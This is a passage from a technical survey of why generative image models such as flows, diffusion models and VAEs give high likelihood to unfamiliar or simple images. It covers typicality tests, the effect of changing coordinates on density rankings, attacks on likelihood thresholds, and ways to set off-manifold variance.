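Neighbouring pixels in real images usually have similar values, so the same thing can happen with real images. Noise of variance τ² lowers the log-density by roughly τ²/2 times the sum of 1/s² over all directions, where s is the density's standard deviation in each direction. For noise with τ = 1.6 brightness levels to cancel a lead of 2,300 nats, s would have to be about 1.3 levels around SVHN images, assuming it is equal in every direction. A flow's density can be that narrow, because dequantization noise is narrower still.

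A single Gaussian still can't account for the size of the lead. When a Gaussian fits its data, the data's average log-likelihood is D/2 nats below the Gaussian's peak, where D is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is 1,536 nats, so no input could lead by more. SVHN's actual lead over CIFAR-10 is 2,300 nats, and that of single-colour images is 6,100. The density must therefore be narrower around simple images than around complex ones. Glow's likelihood formula has a Gaussian term and a volume term. The volume term measures how strongly the flow stretches space around an input, and strong stretching means a narrow density. When Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by log-likelihood, the rank correlation with the volume term was 0.998, where 1 means the same order. The correlation with the Gaussian term was only 0.59.

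### Flows learn to predict pixels from nearby pixels

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain where this stretching comes from. In an affine coupling block, each pixel value x that changes becomes

(x + t) eᵃ,

where a network computes t and a from the unchanged values. The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the a's, so training rewards large ones. But a large a also magnifies x + t, and the Gaussian term falls if the result is far from zero. The block can afford a large a only if −t is a close prediction of x. An image therefore scores high when its pixels are easy to predict from one another. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy allows a gain of 2.3 nats per value.

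The usual coupling layers hide pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so the network sees the immediate neighbours of every hidden pixel. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP on images of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. It predicted the digits' hidden pixels well because adjacent pixels have similar values in both kinds of image. The layers' scaling terms were largest in plain backgrounds and patches of one colour, which makes the density over a hidden pixel narrowest there.

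In one experiment, a flow's blocks alternated between the top and bottom halves of the image, so that they could not predict pixels from their neighbours. The first block predicted the bottom half badly, as expected. The next blocks reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits, whose top half cannot be worked out from the bottom half alone. The first block had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second had decoded it. Flows can learn to encode and decode information this way on one dataset and apply it to another.

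Two changes to the architecture made both shortcuts harder to use. One forced information to pass through three blocks before it could help predict the part of the image it came from. The other added a narrow layer of 10 to 100 numbers to the network inside each block. With either change, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher likelihood than digits on average. Narrowing the layer lowered the likelihood of digits and left that of clothing about the same. For a flow trained on CelebA faces, SVHN images still had a higher likelihood than faces after the changes, but by a smaller margin.

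Flows can tell datasets apart. Kirichenko and colleagues successfully trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN. Ordinary maximum likelihood training does little to produce this separation. They prove that for any bounded density, there is another that matches it on every training image but assigns arbitrarily high density to any finite set of other inputs. The construction leaves the density unchanged in tiny balls around the training images and moves the remaining probability to tiny balls around the chosen inputs.

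Testing on held-out images would reveal that construction, because their density would fall to zero, but it would not reveal a mixture that draws 99% of its samples from a CIFAR-10 model and 1% from an SVHN model. The mixture lowers the log-likelihood of any CIFAR-10 image by at most 0.01 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow trained on SVHN gives SVHN images 2.06 bits per dimension. The 1% weight lowers their log-likelihood by only 4.6 nats, so they would still score about 3,000 nats above the CIFAR-10 images. Average likelihood, on training or test data, hardly changes when a model assigns a little probability to other kinds of data.

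Coupling blocks can't be the whole explanation, since PixelCNNs and VAEs don't have them. Lu and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 test images with several kinds of model and found that smooth, plain images nearly always came first. The rank correlation with how small the images become under JPEG compression was 0.90 for a PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model. DINOv2 was the one clear exception on CIFAR-10, but it followed the same pattern on larger images from ImageNet. It learns image features and has no density of its own, so its ranking came from an estimate based on its derivatives.

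Lu and colleagues also trained models on a single image, the one that the full models had given the lowest density. The resulting Glow ranked the test images much as the full model did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two stages of training. The correlations for iGPT, an autoregressive model, were 0.96 and 0.94. PixelCNN++ reached only 0.13 and instead seemed to rank images by their resemblance to the training image. An untrained Glow already had a correlation of 0.48, so part of its ranking comes from the architecture, but an untrained iGPT had almost none. A model can thus learn to score simple images highly without having seen any. Learning that nearby pixels are alike would produce this result, but Lu and colleagues do not establish the cause.

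### The densest images of a diffusion model

If simple images score so highly, the highest likelihoods may belong to images that the model never generates. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for such images in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. If a diffusion model is stopped partway from noise to image, at noise level t, the partly denoised image could still become many different clean images. They looked for the one with the highest probability density.

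They derived a differential equation that follows the most probable image as the noise decreases, provided that this image changes smoothly. The equation requires second and third derivatives of the log-density, which cost too much to compute for images. If the data were Gaussian, the expensive term would vanish and leave

dy/dt = f(t) y − g(t)² ∇log p_t(y),

where f and g come from the noise schedule. This is a cheap approximation for real images. The probability flow ODE has the same form with half of g², so the search follows the score function twice as strongly as ordinary deterministic sampling.

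The procedure runs an ordinary sampler down to noise level t and then follows this equation to the end. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared the results with 512 ordinary completions of the same half-finished images, and none of those had a higher likelihood. The method isn't guaranteed to find the image with the highest likelihood, but it finds images with far higher likelihood than ordinary sampling does.

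With larger models of faces, churches and ImageNet photographs, the result depended on the noise level at which the search began. Starting at high noise produced blank images, starting at moderate noise produced pictures that looked like cartoons, and starting at low noise produced blurry photographs. The training sets contained no cartoons. The cartoons probably appeared because a half-finished image at moderate noise has its outlines but not its textures, and the completion with the highest probability density leaves the textures out.

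They also blurred 192 photographs of faces by six different amounts. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across the originals and blurred copies, log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information the image contained, measured by the size of its PNG file. The blurred copies probably inflate this figure, because blurring both raises the likelihood and makes an image easier to compress.

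*Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, tested whether density also controls detail among realistic images. Researchers already knew that shrinking the random noise from which a diffusion model starts gives a smoother version of the same scene. Shrinking the noise raises the noise's density, but need not raise the density of the finished image. The paper therefore followed a small change in the starting noise through the whole sampler to see whether it moved the finished image towards higher log-density. It did for 97% of starting points in a CIFAR-10 model, and for all of those tested in EDM2, a model of 512 × 512 ImageNet photographs.

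They then built a sampler that aims for a chosen quantile q of the log-density, so that q = 0.99 asks for an image denser than 99% of samples. At each step it multiplies the score function by

1 + √(2D) Φ⁻¹(q) / |σ_t ∇log p_t|².

Here σ_t is the current noise level, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a Gaussian reaches quantile q. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, with q = 0.99 and a score function of length √D/σ_t, the factor is only about 1.06. Raising the density this way in EDM2 and Stable Diffusion gave smoother pictures, and lowering it gave richer textures.

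### Density between separate pieces of the data

Besides simplicity, gaps in the data can cause flows to misplace density. The data may come in separate pieces, such as two classes with nothing in between. Most flows start from a single Gaussian, which has positive density everywhere in a connected space. A continuous transformation can bend and stretch this space but can't tear it, so the flow has to leave some density between the pieces.

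Jang and colleagues showed the effect on two-dimensional toy data: two interlocking half-moons, three spirals, and two circles, one inside the other. They took 1,000 points from each curve, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and trained RealNVP models. They plotted the region where each model's density exceeded 0.01. When the starting distribution had fewer Gaussians than the data had curves, this region included bridges between the curves. When each curve had its own Gaussian and the training used the labels, the regions around the curves were generally separate.

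They also state a theorem that with too few Gaussians, the region above a suitable threshold can never have the right number of pieces. This is too strong, because in one dimension a flow can turn a single Gaussian into two narrow peaks with arbitrarily little density between them by stretching the middle of the Gaussian far enough. The density there can't be zero, and how low it gets depends on how much the network can stretch. Suppose a flow stretches distances by at most a factor L and gives equal probability to two pieces a distance w apart. A standard inequality for Gaussians implies that when w/L is small, at least about 0.4w/L of the probability lies between the pieces. With w = 2 and L = 100, that is 0.8%.

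In high dimensions, even a bridge with so little probability can have a log-likelihood almost as high as that of real data. If the model is equally thin around the bridge and the data, the term −(k/2) log(2πs²) is the same for both. If the density along the surface is a hundred times lower on the bridge, its log-likelihood is then only 4.6 nats lower than that of the data, and few thresholds would detect the difference.

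Fetaya and colleagues built flows that gave each class its own Gaussian, but these flows still accepted every blend of CIFAR-10 images, so separate Gaussians may not be enough for photographs. Blends are also smoother than the original images, and flows tend to give simple images high likelihood, which may hide any gap between the classes.

### Slopes that the data leave undetermined

Data that lie exactly on a manifold constrain a model's values there, but not how those values change when an input moves off it. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that Anders and colleagues proved in 2020. On a smooth manifold of lower dimension than the space around it, one can choose the slopes a function should have in the normal directions at each point. If the chosen slopes are the gradient of some function, there is a smooth function that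 is zero on the manifold and has exactly those slopes. Adding it to any fitted function leaves every value on the data unchanged.

A density has less freedom, because its total probability must remain 1, but it can still change without changing the likelihood of the training data. The earlier model of the circle of radius 1 centres its density on the circle, with s = 0.01. A second model, with s = 0.005 and its density centred at radius 1.0059, gives every point of the circle the same log-likelihood, because the gain from being thinner cancels the loss from being off-centre. The first model's log-density has practically no slope at the circle, while the second's rises outwards at 235 nats per unit of distance. A third model centred just inside the circle would have the opposite slope, and the three can't be told apart by the likelihood they give the training data.

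The theorem shows only that such functions exist. Mackey and colleagues point out that a network's limited capacity and its training process also constrain its behaviour off the manifold. But nothing in the data ensures that these constraints make the density fall in every normal direction.

### What a different off-manifold variance would change

A larger off-manifold variance should shrink the likelihood advantage of simple images without reversing it. Suppose photographs vary by 5 brightness levels in some direction and house numbers by 2. A density that fits each of them with dequantization noise gives the house numbers an advantage of about 0.91 nats in that direction, because it can be narrower around them. If both contain noise with a standard deviation of 10 levels, the widths become 11.2 and 10.2 levels, and the advantage falls to 0.09 nats. Adding the same noise to both can't reverse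 the advantage, because the simpler dataset stays narrower. The follow-up by Karczewski and colleagues is consistent with this. In EDM2, the correlation between low density and large PNG files was strongest, at up to 84%, when the images contained substantial noise.

The noise test on SVHN doesn't contradict this, because it added noise only to the house numbers and left the model as thin as before. It shows that the high scores of house numbers are fragile, but doesn't suggest that a wider model would rank them lower.

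Experiments with generative adversarial networks (GANs) show that a model can give high likelihood to unfamiliar images even when its variance is the same everywhere. A GAN turns a short list of random numbers into an image and is trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, so it defines a surface but no density. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, gave several GANs a density by adding Gaussian noise of one fixed variance around the surface. They set this variance to each GAN's average squared error in reproducing its training images. Although the variance could no longer be smaller around simple images, a GAN trained only on photographs of blue herons still gave SVHN and single-colour images higher log-likelihoods than new photographs of herons.

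The surface itself was in the wrong place. Friedman and Weiss searched for the closest image that the GAN could produce to each of many inputs. It could often reproduce a plain colour or a house number better than a heron, including herons from its training set, for which it produced a realistic picture of a different bird. In the flat model, being closer to the surface is worth

(|n_heron|² − |n_other|²) / 2s²

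nats to the other image. Increasing s makes this advantage smaller, and decreasing s makes it larger, but no value of s gives the heron an advantage in distance. Only the density along the surface could do that.

Changing s affects the bridges between separate pieces in much the same way. A smaller s makes a bridge narrower, so a random input is less likely to land on it, but a search that follows the gradient can still find it. A larger s makes a bridge wider and can join pieces that were separate. Removing a bridge requires a different starting distribution or a transformation that can stretch more. A minimum variance also would not prevent a model from assigning 1% of its probability to house numbers.

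Of these causes, off-manifold variance can most directly affect the undetermined slopes. Adding noise to the training data supplies examples off the manifold, and by Tweedie's formula the correct slope at a noisy point then leads back to its denoised version. This works only at distances from the manifold that the noise reaches. With σ = 0.01 and the 3,046 normal directions of CIFAR-10, nearly all noisy examples lie about 0.55 from the manifold, where pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An image of random pixels is many times farther away, and the model's behaviour there still depends on the network.

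## What a likelihood threshold can and cannot guarantee

Errors in the models explain many of the failures described so far. If a model had no errors, so that p was exactly the density of the data, a likelihood threshold would have some provable properties, but these would restrain an adversary less than one might expect.

### A small region is not a safe one

Let A be the region that the threshold accepts, where p(x) ≥ τ. Its probability can't exceed 1, and the density is at least τ everywhere in it, so

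1 ≥ ∫_A p(x) dx ≥ τ · volume(A).

The volume of A is therefore at most 1/τ. Like the earlier counting argument for noise images, this bound holds even if the density is badly wrong. Uesato and colleagues used a threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension for their PixelCNN detector. At that threshold, a model can accept at most one in 10^3,070 of all possible images of CIFAR-10's size, but their attack still got past the detector every time.

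The bound protects only against someone who guesses at random. A lock with 3,072 dials of 256 positions each has about 10^7,398 combinations, but if it clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct position, a thief who listens for the clicks can open it in fewer than 800,000 turns. A log-likelihood gives similar feedback on partial progress, and one evaluation of its gradient gives the direction to turn every dial.

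A region of tiny volume can also be close to almost every input. Images whose average brightness is within 10^−100 of mid-grey fill only about 10^−98 of the space of images, but nearly every image of random pixels can be moved into that region by changing each pixel value by at most four levels. Fetaya and colleagues point out that the case for generative classifiers relies on the assumption that few inputs can lie near a set of mistakes with little volume. This assumption is false in their counterexample of a ball inside a shell. The distance bound for smoothed densities is more useful against an adversary because it limits where accepted inputs can be, not only their total volume.

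### The typical set

A threshold also accepts every input with a higher density than typical data. For a Gaussian in k dimensions with standard deviation s, the log-likelihood at distance r from the centre is r²/2s² nats below its peak. The average of r² is ks², so the log-likelihood at the centre is k/2 nats above the average for samples. With k = 100, that is 50 nats, or about seven standard deviations of the log-likelihood. Yet samples almost never fall near the centre, because the volume at distance r grows like r^(k−1). Nearly all of them lie close to r = s√k. For k = 100, the chance that a sample falls within half that radius is less than one in 10¹³.

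The typical set makes this precise. It contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is within some ε of its average, H, which is called the entropy. For the Gaussian, the condition is

½ |k − r²/s²| ≤ ε,

which describes a thin shell that leaves out the centre.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that unfamiliar images with high likelihoods are like the Gaussian's centre, where density is high but samples rarely fall. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they had tried, but they never saw the model generate one. They therefore proposed a two-sided test that averages the negative log-likelihood over a batch of M inputs and rejects the batch if the result is too far above or below the training average. They set the limit so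 that only 1% of many batches of size M drawn from held-out data exceeded it.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. It did badly when the two kinds of image had similar likelihoods. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average for held-out faces was, so no limit on that distance could have separated them. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave letters of the alphabet almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. Larger batches help when the averages differ, but a filter that has to judge one input at a time can't use them.

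An attacker can satisfy the two-sided test by stopping a raising attack earlier. Instead of maximising log p(x), the search minimises

(log p(x) + H)².

The attack may not even need a gradient. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives random pixels a far lower likelihood than photographs and plain colours a far higher one. If the attacker gradually blends random pixels into a plain colour, the log-likelihood must pass through the training average, and the attacker can find that point in a few dozen evaluations by repeatedly halving the interval. In the Gaussian example, an input with an offset of 10s in one direction and zero in the other 99 has exactly the average log-likelihood, although a real sample would almost never be ten standard deviations out in any direction.

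The test also gives an adversary a new way to cause false alarms. With 100 normal directions, moving a typical real point straight to the surface raises its log-likelihood by the same 50 nats, which is enough for rejection if the log-likelihood varies little along the surface. Such an attack only removes noise from the image, so ordinary smoothing might also cause false alarms.

Detection can still make attacks harder. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020), an attack had to change an image roughly twice as much to fool the generative classifiers as to fool a standard network, and even more to fool the detector as well. The detector was only partly robust to this combined attack.

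*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) objects that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses contains sequences with about 75 heads. It leaves out the all-heads sequence, although this is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. So the typical set's small size and high probability aren't reasons to prefer it.

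### A change of coordinates can reorder densities

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density measures how anomalous an object is. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an object counts as an anomaly shouldn't depend on how it is represented. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about the object, so it shouldn't affect whether the object counts as an anomaly. But it changes the density, just as a flow's transformation does.

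Suppose the light intensity u at a pixel runs from 0 to 1 with density 1.5 − u, so that dark pixels are more common. The density is 1.46 for a dark pixel with u = 0.04 and 0.69 for a bright one with u = 0.81. Many image files store something close to the square root of intensity, v = √u. The density of v is 2v times that of u, which gives 0.58 for the dark pixel and 1.24 for the bright one, so the dark pixel now seems more unusual even though neither pixel has changed.

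Switching from u to v raises the log-likelihood of a CIFAR-sized image whose stored values are all 0.9 by about 4,600 nats relative to one whose values are all 0.2. That is twice SVHN's log-likelihood lead over CIFAR-10. Rotating the coordinates or rescaling them all by the same factor can't reorder inputs, because it changes every log-density equally.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce any ranking. Let s(x) be the density that someone wants each point to have, where s is continuous and never falls below some positive number. Leave every coordinate unchanged except the last, and replace that with

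z_D = ∫₀^(x_D) p(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(D−1), t) dt.

The change of variables stretches space at x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) divided by that factor, which is s(x). The proof requires p to be positive throughout a convex region. Choosing s = 1 gives every input the same density, so neither a threshold nor a two-sided test can tell inputs apart.

Fixing the overall distribution in advance, as a flow does by mapping the data to a standard Gaussian, doesn't help. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can provably exchange the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The construction first makes the density uniform and finds a region where the two points lie opposite each other at the same distance from a centre. It then rotates the points at that distance by half a circle, and those farther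 out by less and less. This rotation preserves volume, so the density stays uniform, and undoing the first step restores the original distribution.

Their most concrete example uses coloured pixels. Nearly all are shades of black, spread over a cube with a volume of 1,000 units, and about one in a thousand is white, confined to a volume of one unit. Both groups have a density of about 0.001, so a perfect density model scores the white pixels as about as normal as the black ones. It flags only a particular dark grey, which a viewer would hardly notice.

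They recommend a density ratio, p(x)/p_BG(x), where the background density p_BG describes how anomalies are expected to be distributed. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The developer then has to specify what counts as an anomaly, which would otherwise depend on the data's file format.

Le Lan and Dinh warn that bad actors could use their construction to manipulate a detector's results without altering the model. They would need control over how inputs are represented, for example through the software between a camera and the detector. A likelihood adversary who can change only the input cannot change how the density ranks inputs. But the theorem means that a perfect density may already rank some harmful inputs highly, so the adversary would not need to search for them. A density ratio could correct such a ranking, but the adversary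 can follow its gradient as easily as a density's.

### When a threshold is the best possible test

A plain threshold on p(x) is equivalent to a threshold on a density ratio whose background is uniform in the chosen coordinates. Järve and colleagues prove that if outliers really are uniform in those coordinates, no other test catches more of them at the same false-alarm rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best way to separate two known distributions is to rank inputs by the ratio of their densities. If the outlier density is constant, this ranking is the same as ranking by p(x).

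The volume argument leads to the same result. Compare A with any other region B that accepts the same share of the data. The part of A outside B holds as much probability as the part of B outside A. The density is at least τ in the first part and below τ in the second, so B needs at least as much volume as A. The probability that a uniform outlier lands in a region is proportional to the region's volume, so A accepts the fewest. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the typical set isn't the smallest set of high probability, so their test loses some power against uniform outliers.

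In pixel coordinates, uniform outliers are images of random static, which are rarely what a developer worries about. Järve and colleagues suspect that coordinates in which the outliers are uniform always exist. Under mild conditions, applying Le Lan and Dinh's construction to the outliers' density instead of the data's produces such coordinates. But this requires knowing the outliers' density, and anyone who knows it can compute the ratio directly.

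Features learned by a classifier might come closer to such coordinates than pixels do, but the evidence is mixed. When the likelihood of such features was used to tell CIFAR-10 images from clearly different datasets, the area under the curve was 91.7%, compared with 93.5% for the best rival method. For a 200-class version of ImageNet and similar-looking outliers, it was only 52%, close to guessing, while the best rival reached 84%. Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model may have been too small for 200 classes.

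The optimality result is about how many outliers pass the test on average when inputs are chosen uniformly. A likelihood adversary needs only one, and will look for it where the test is weakest.

### Whether the model or the method is at fault

Zhang and colleagues agree that detection is impossible without assumptions about the outliers, and their proof doesn't involve coordinates. A test that reduces each input to one number can't distinguish between two distributions if that number is distributed the same way under both. Suppose we move every sample from a standard Gaussian in the plane to the diagonal line through the origin, keeping its distance from the origin. The log-likelihoods of the samples under the Gaussian still have the same distribution as before. A likelihood threshold and a two-sided test on single inputs therefore both do no better than guessing at telling the moved samples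 from the originals. An adversary who knows the test can follow the proof to construct outliers that the test can't distinguish from the data.

They disagree that a perfect density would fail on the image datasets researchers have used. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, however many samples they took. If house numbers never occur in that distribution, their true density is zero, and a model that gives them high density is wrong. This error can have very little effect on the average log-likelihood, as in the mixture of CIFAR-10 and SVHN models in the previous section. In one of their examples, the real distribution gives equal probability to a million images and none to 100 images of another kind. A model that moves 0.01% of the probability to those 100 makes each of them more probable than any real image, yet the average log-likelihood of real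 images falls by only 0.0001 nats.

The typicality explanation also has the odd consequence that a wrong model can detect outliers better than the right one, because it allows outliers to occur within the data distribution. To demonstrate this, Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted the samples worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45. But it ranked photographs of celebrities as more suspicious than the samples 98% of the time, compared with 96% for the true density. They think the two-sided test succeeds because it corrects a known error in the models, not because typicality is the right definition of normal.

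They also reply to Le Lan and Dinh that no change of coordinates can turn a density of zero into a positive one. Le Lan and Dinh answer, correctly, that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes every density positive. But a change of coordinates can swap the ranks of two inputs only if it stretches the space around them by factors whose logarithms differ by more than the gap in log-density. Suppose the data carry noise of σ = 0.01 and an image of a house number is at a distance of 5 from the nearest photograph. The distance alone lowers its log-density by 125,000 nats. To cancel this, the new coordinates would have to compress the space around the house number, relative to the space around photographs, by a factor of more than 10¹⁷ in each of the 3,072 dimensions. No ordinary image format compresses space that much. An ordinary change of coordinates can, however, reverse differences of a few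 thousand nats between images close to the data, as the square-root example shows.

Estimation error therefore seems the better explanation for house numbers, though the assumption that they lie outside the distribution of photographs can't be tested. This explanation is less convincing for very plain images, since a photograph of clear sky could belong to the data and correctly have a high density.

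If raising attacks succeed because of estimation error, they work by finding points outside the data where the model wrongly assigns high likelihood, and a perfect model would have no such points. But it would still be vulnerable to lowering attacks. If its density is zero everywhere outside the data manifold, even the smallest step off the manifold sends the log-likelihood to minus infinity.

### Conditions that rule out adversarial examples

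Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved a positive result for classifiers. They consider a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data. The theorem has two main conditions:

- The model is invariant to every transformation that leaves the labels of the data unchanged, such as small shifts of an image. Each training example then stands for all its transformed versions.
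- The model's uncertainty rises fast enough away from these examples. Uncertainty here means the mutual information between the network's weights and the label, which is high where the networks disagree.

The proof assumes that there are two classes, that no input belongs to both, and that the model gives every training example its correct label with probability 1. The model's output is continuous, so around each example there is a ball in which the correct label has a probability above 1 − ε, say 90%. Outside all the balls, the second condition requires the uncertainty to exceed the entropy of a 90–10 prediction, about 0.33 nats. The entropy of the model's prediction is at least as large as this uncertainty, so neither label can have a probability above 90%. Every input is therefore either close to a training example and correctly labelled, or labelled without confidence.

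Gal and Smith stress that they haven't proved such a model exists. The second condition assumes much of what a defender would like to prove, and the theorem doesn't specify how large the balls are. If they are tiny, an invisible change can turn a confident prediction into an uncertain one. This is the equivalent of a lowering attack, although it isn't an adversarial example under their definition, which requires a confident answer. For a density model, the second condition corresponds to an upper limit on off-manifold variance that holds everywhere, including where there are no data to fit. The counterexample by Fetaya and colleagues shows why a nearly perfect average fit isn't enough to meet this condition.

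*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) is less hopeful. It shows that if a smooth generative model produces the data, there is an upper limit on how robust any classifier can be. The two results are compatible because the idealised model may decline to give a confident label. A generator that turns one class smoothly into another produces images in between, and the idealised model can be safe on those images only by being unsure.

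Gal and Smith approximated the ideal with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow way to sample networks that fit the data. They tested it on artificial digits whose true density they could calculate. An attack that changed each pixel value by up to 0.1 altered the label of 52% of images for an ordinary network and 14% for the Bayesian one. Random noise of the same size altered 3% and 10%, so the attack on the Bayesian network was hardly better than noise.

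This method is too slow for large networks. Dropout, a common and faster approximation, samples networks by switching off random units, but it left "holes" far from the data where the model was wrongly confident. Gal and Smith found these holes without gradients by laying a grid over a two-dimensional map of digit images, measuring the model's uncertainty at each point, and picking points far from any training example where the model was confident. In a small test, the model labelled 76% of the resulting meaningless images with more than 90% confidence, compared with 60% for a gradient attack. Averaging several dropout models filled some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, an ensemble of five raised the area under the curve for detecting attacked images from 0.63 to 0.77.

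## Ways to set off-manifold variance in a model

A developer can set the off-manifold variance by restricting the model's parameters so that no part of its density can become thinner than a chosen limit, or by adding noise of a known size to the data and letting the model learn the resulting thickness. Hybrid adversarial training also widens the model's density, but the amount depends on the attacks and is not chosen directly. Researchers developed most of these methods to improve density estimates or samples, so there is little evidence about how well they resist attacks.

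### Limits on the components of a mixture

In a mixture of Gaussians, one component can collapse onto a single data point while the others cover the rest. Hathaway (1985), in *A Constrained Formulation of Maximum-Likelihood Estimation for Normal Mixture Distributions*, showed that in one dimension maximum likelihood has a proper solution if no component's variance is allowed to be more than c times another's. This solution approaches the true mixture as data accumulate. If c = 100 and one component needs a standard deviation of 1 to cover the bulk of the data, no other can have a standard deviation below 0.1.

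Hathaway's extension to several dimensions requires that, in every direction, each component's variance be at least a fixed fraction of any other's. Rocci, Gattone and Di Mari (2016), in *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling*, value this version because a linear change of coordinates doesn't affect it. But the same property makes it useless against collapse onto a surface. Suppose the data lie on a line in the plane, and several components lie along it. Making every component ten times thinner across the line preserves all the ratios and raises the log-likelihood of every point by 2.3 nats, and this can be repeated without limit.

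García-Escudero, Gordaliza and colleagues, in *Avoiding Spurious Local Maximizers in Mixture Modeling*, limit a different ratio, that of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue across all the covariance matrices. According to *Consistency for constrained maximum likelihood estimation and clustering* (2023), the smallest eigenvalue controls the height of a component's peak. If this limit, c, is 100, no component can have a standard deviation in any direction smaller than a tenth of the largest in the mixture.

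García-Escudero and colleagues fit the mixture by adapting the usual procedure, which alternates between assigning points to components and recomputing each component's covariance. After each round, their algorithm raises every eigenvalue below m to m and lowers every eigenvalue above cm to cm, choosing the m that reduces the likelihood least. They tested it on 100 points from two components in the plane, with a true eigenvalue ratio of 6. With c = 6, 993 of 1,000 random starts found roughly the right mixture, compared with 534 with practically no limit on the ratio.

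Even this limit doesn't set an absolute thickness. Fitting a curved manifold takes many short components, and if they all get shorter along the manifold, they can also get thinner across it. Rocci and colleagues describe a method by Ingrassia (2004) that bounds the eigenvalues themselves, keeping them between √c and 1/√c for some c below 1. With c = 10⁻⁸, no standard deviation can fall below 0.01. This gives s a minimum, but one that depends on the units. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the same c allows a density 255 times thinner relative to the images.

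### Decoder variance

A VAE with a Gaussian decoder is an infinite mixture of Gaussians, one for each value of the latent variable z. Mattei and Frellsen (2018) proved in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models* that its likelihood has no upper limit if the decoder can output any covariance, even when the decoder has a single hidden unit. In their construction, the decoder produces the same training image for every z and varies only the width of the noise around it.

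They also proved that a floor removes the problem. If every eigenvalue of the decoder's covariance is at least ξ, the log-likelihood of an image can't exceed

−(D/2) log(2πξ).

A developer can enforce the floor by adding a constant to the variances that the decoder produces. For CIFAR-10 with brightness from 0 to 1, a floor of s = 0.01 caps the log-likelihood at about 11,300 nats, which means no image can score better than 2.68 bits per dimension. The Glow model in the previous sections gave single-colour images 0.59 bits per dimension, so a floor limits how much better simple images can score than others.

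The variance floor also limits attacks that lower the log-likelihood. A Gaussian with a variance of at least ξ in every direction is the same as a narrower Gaussian with independent noise of variance ξ added. The whole model is therefore some other distribution with this noise added, so the earlier bound on these attacks applies with σ² = ξ. The bound holds for every input by construction in a VAE or a finite mixture with an absolute floor, but only approximately in a trained flow.

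This guarantee has two limitations. If the variance is fixed at ξ, the bound on attacks that raise the log-likelihood depends on the distance to the nearest image the decoder can produce, and some of the images it can produce may be unlike the data. Users of a VAE also normally see only the ELBO, which an adversary can lower further by causing errors in the encoder's output.

Many developers train VAEs to minimise the mean squared error of the reconstruction. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020), in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders*, point out that this is the same as fixing s = 1, which is as wide as the whole brightness range if brightness runs from 0 to 1. Some developers multiply the KL term in the ELBO by a weight β, which amounts to fixing the variance at β. (The paper gives β/2, but its own formulas lead to β.)

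Rybkin and colleagues instead use the variance with the highest likelihood, which is the mean squared error, so a more accurate decoder gets a smaller off-manifold variance. Suppose a decoder reproduces CIFAR-10 images with a root-mean-square error of 0.1. Changing s from 1 to 0.1 raises the decoder's term in the log-likelihood by about 5,600 nats. But it also raises the limit on the damage from an attack that changes every value by 8/255, from about 11 nats to about 1,100.

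They found that a single variance shared by all images trained stably without a lower limit on it. Giving each pixel its own variance was less stable, and in that case they kept the standard deviation above about half the gap between neighbouring brightness values. They judged the results by the ELBO and the quality of generated images. Mattei and Frellsen were concerned with fitting and with filling in missing data, and neither work is about attacks.

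### Noise on whole-number pixels

Dequantization limits the average log-density, but its noise is so small that it gives almost no protection against a lowering attack. The smallest possible change to a stored image, one level in one pixel value, is 3.5 standard deviations of this noise.

Uniform noise also makes the exact density of dequantized images change abruptly. The density is constant within a small cube around each image, and beyond the cube's wall it is zero if the neighbouring image never occurs in the data. Gaussian noise of the same variance keeps the log-likelihood finite. With Gaussian noise, changing all 3,072 values of an image exactly on the data manifold by one level would lower the log-likelihood by at most 18,400 nats. The attack on Glow at this budget lowered it by about 6,200 nats.

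### Inflating and deflating a density

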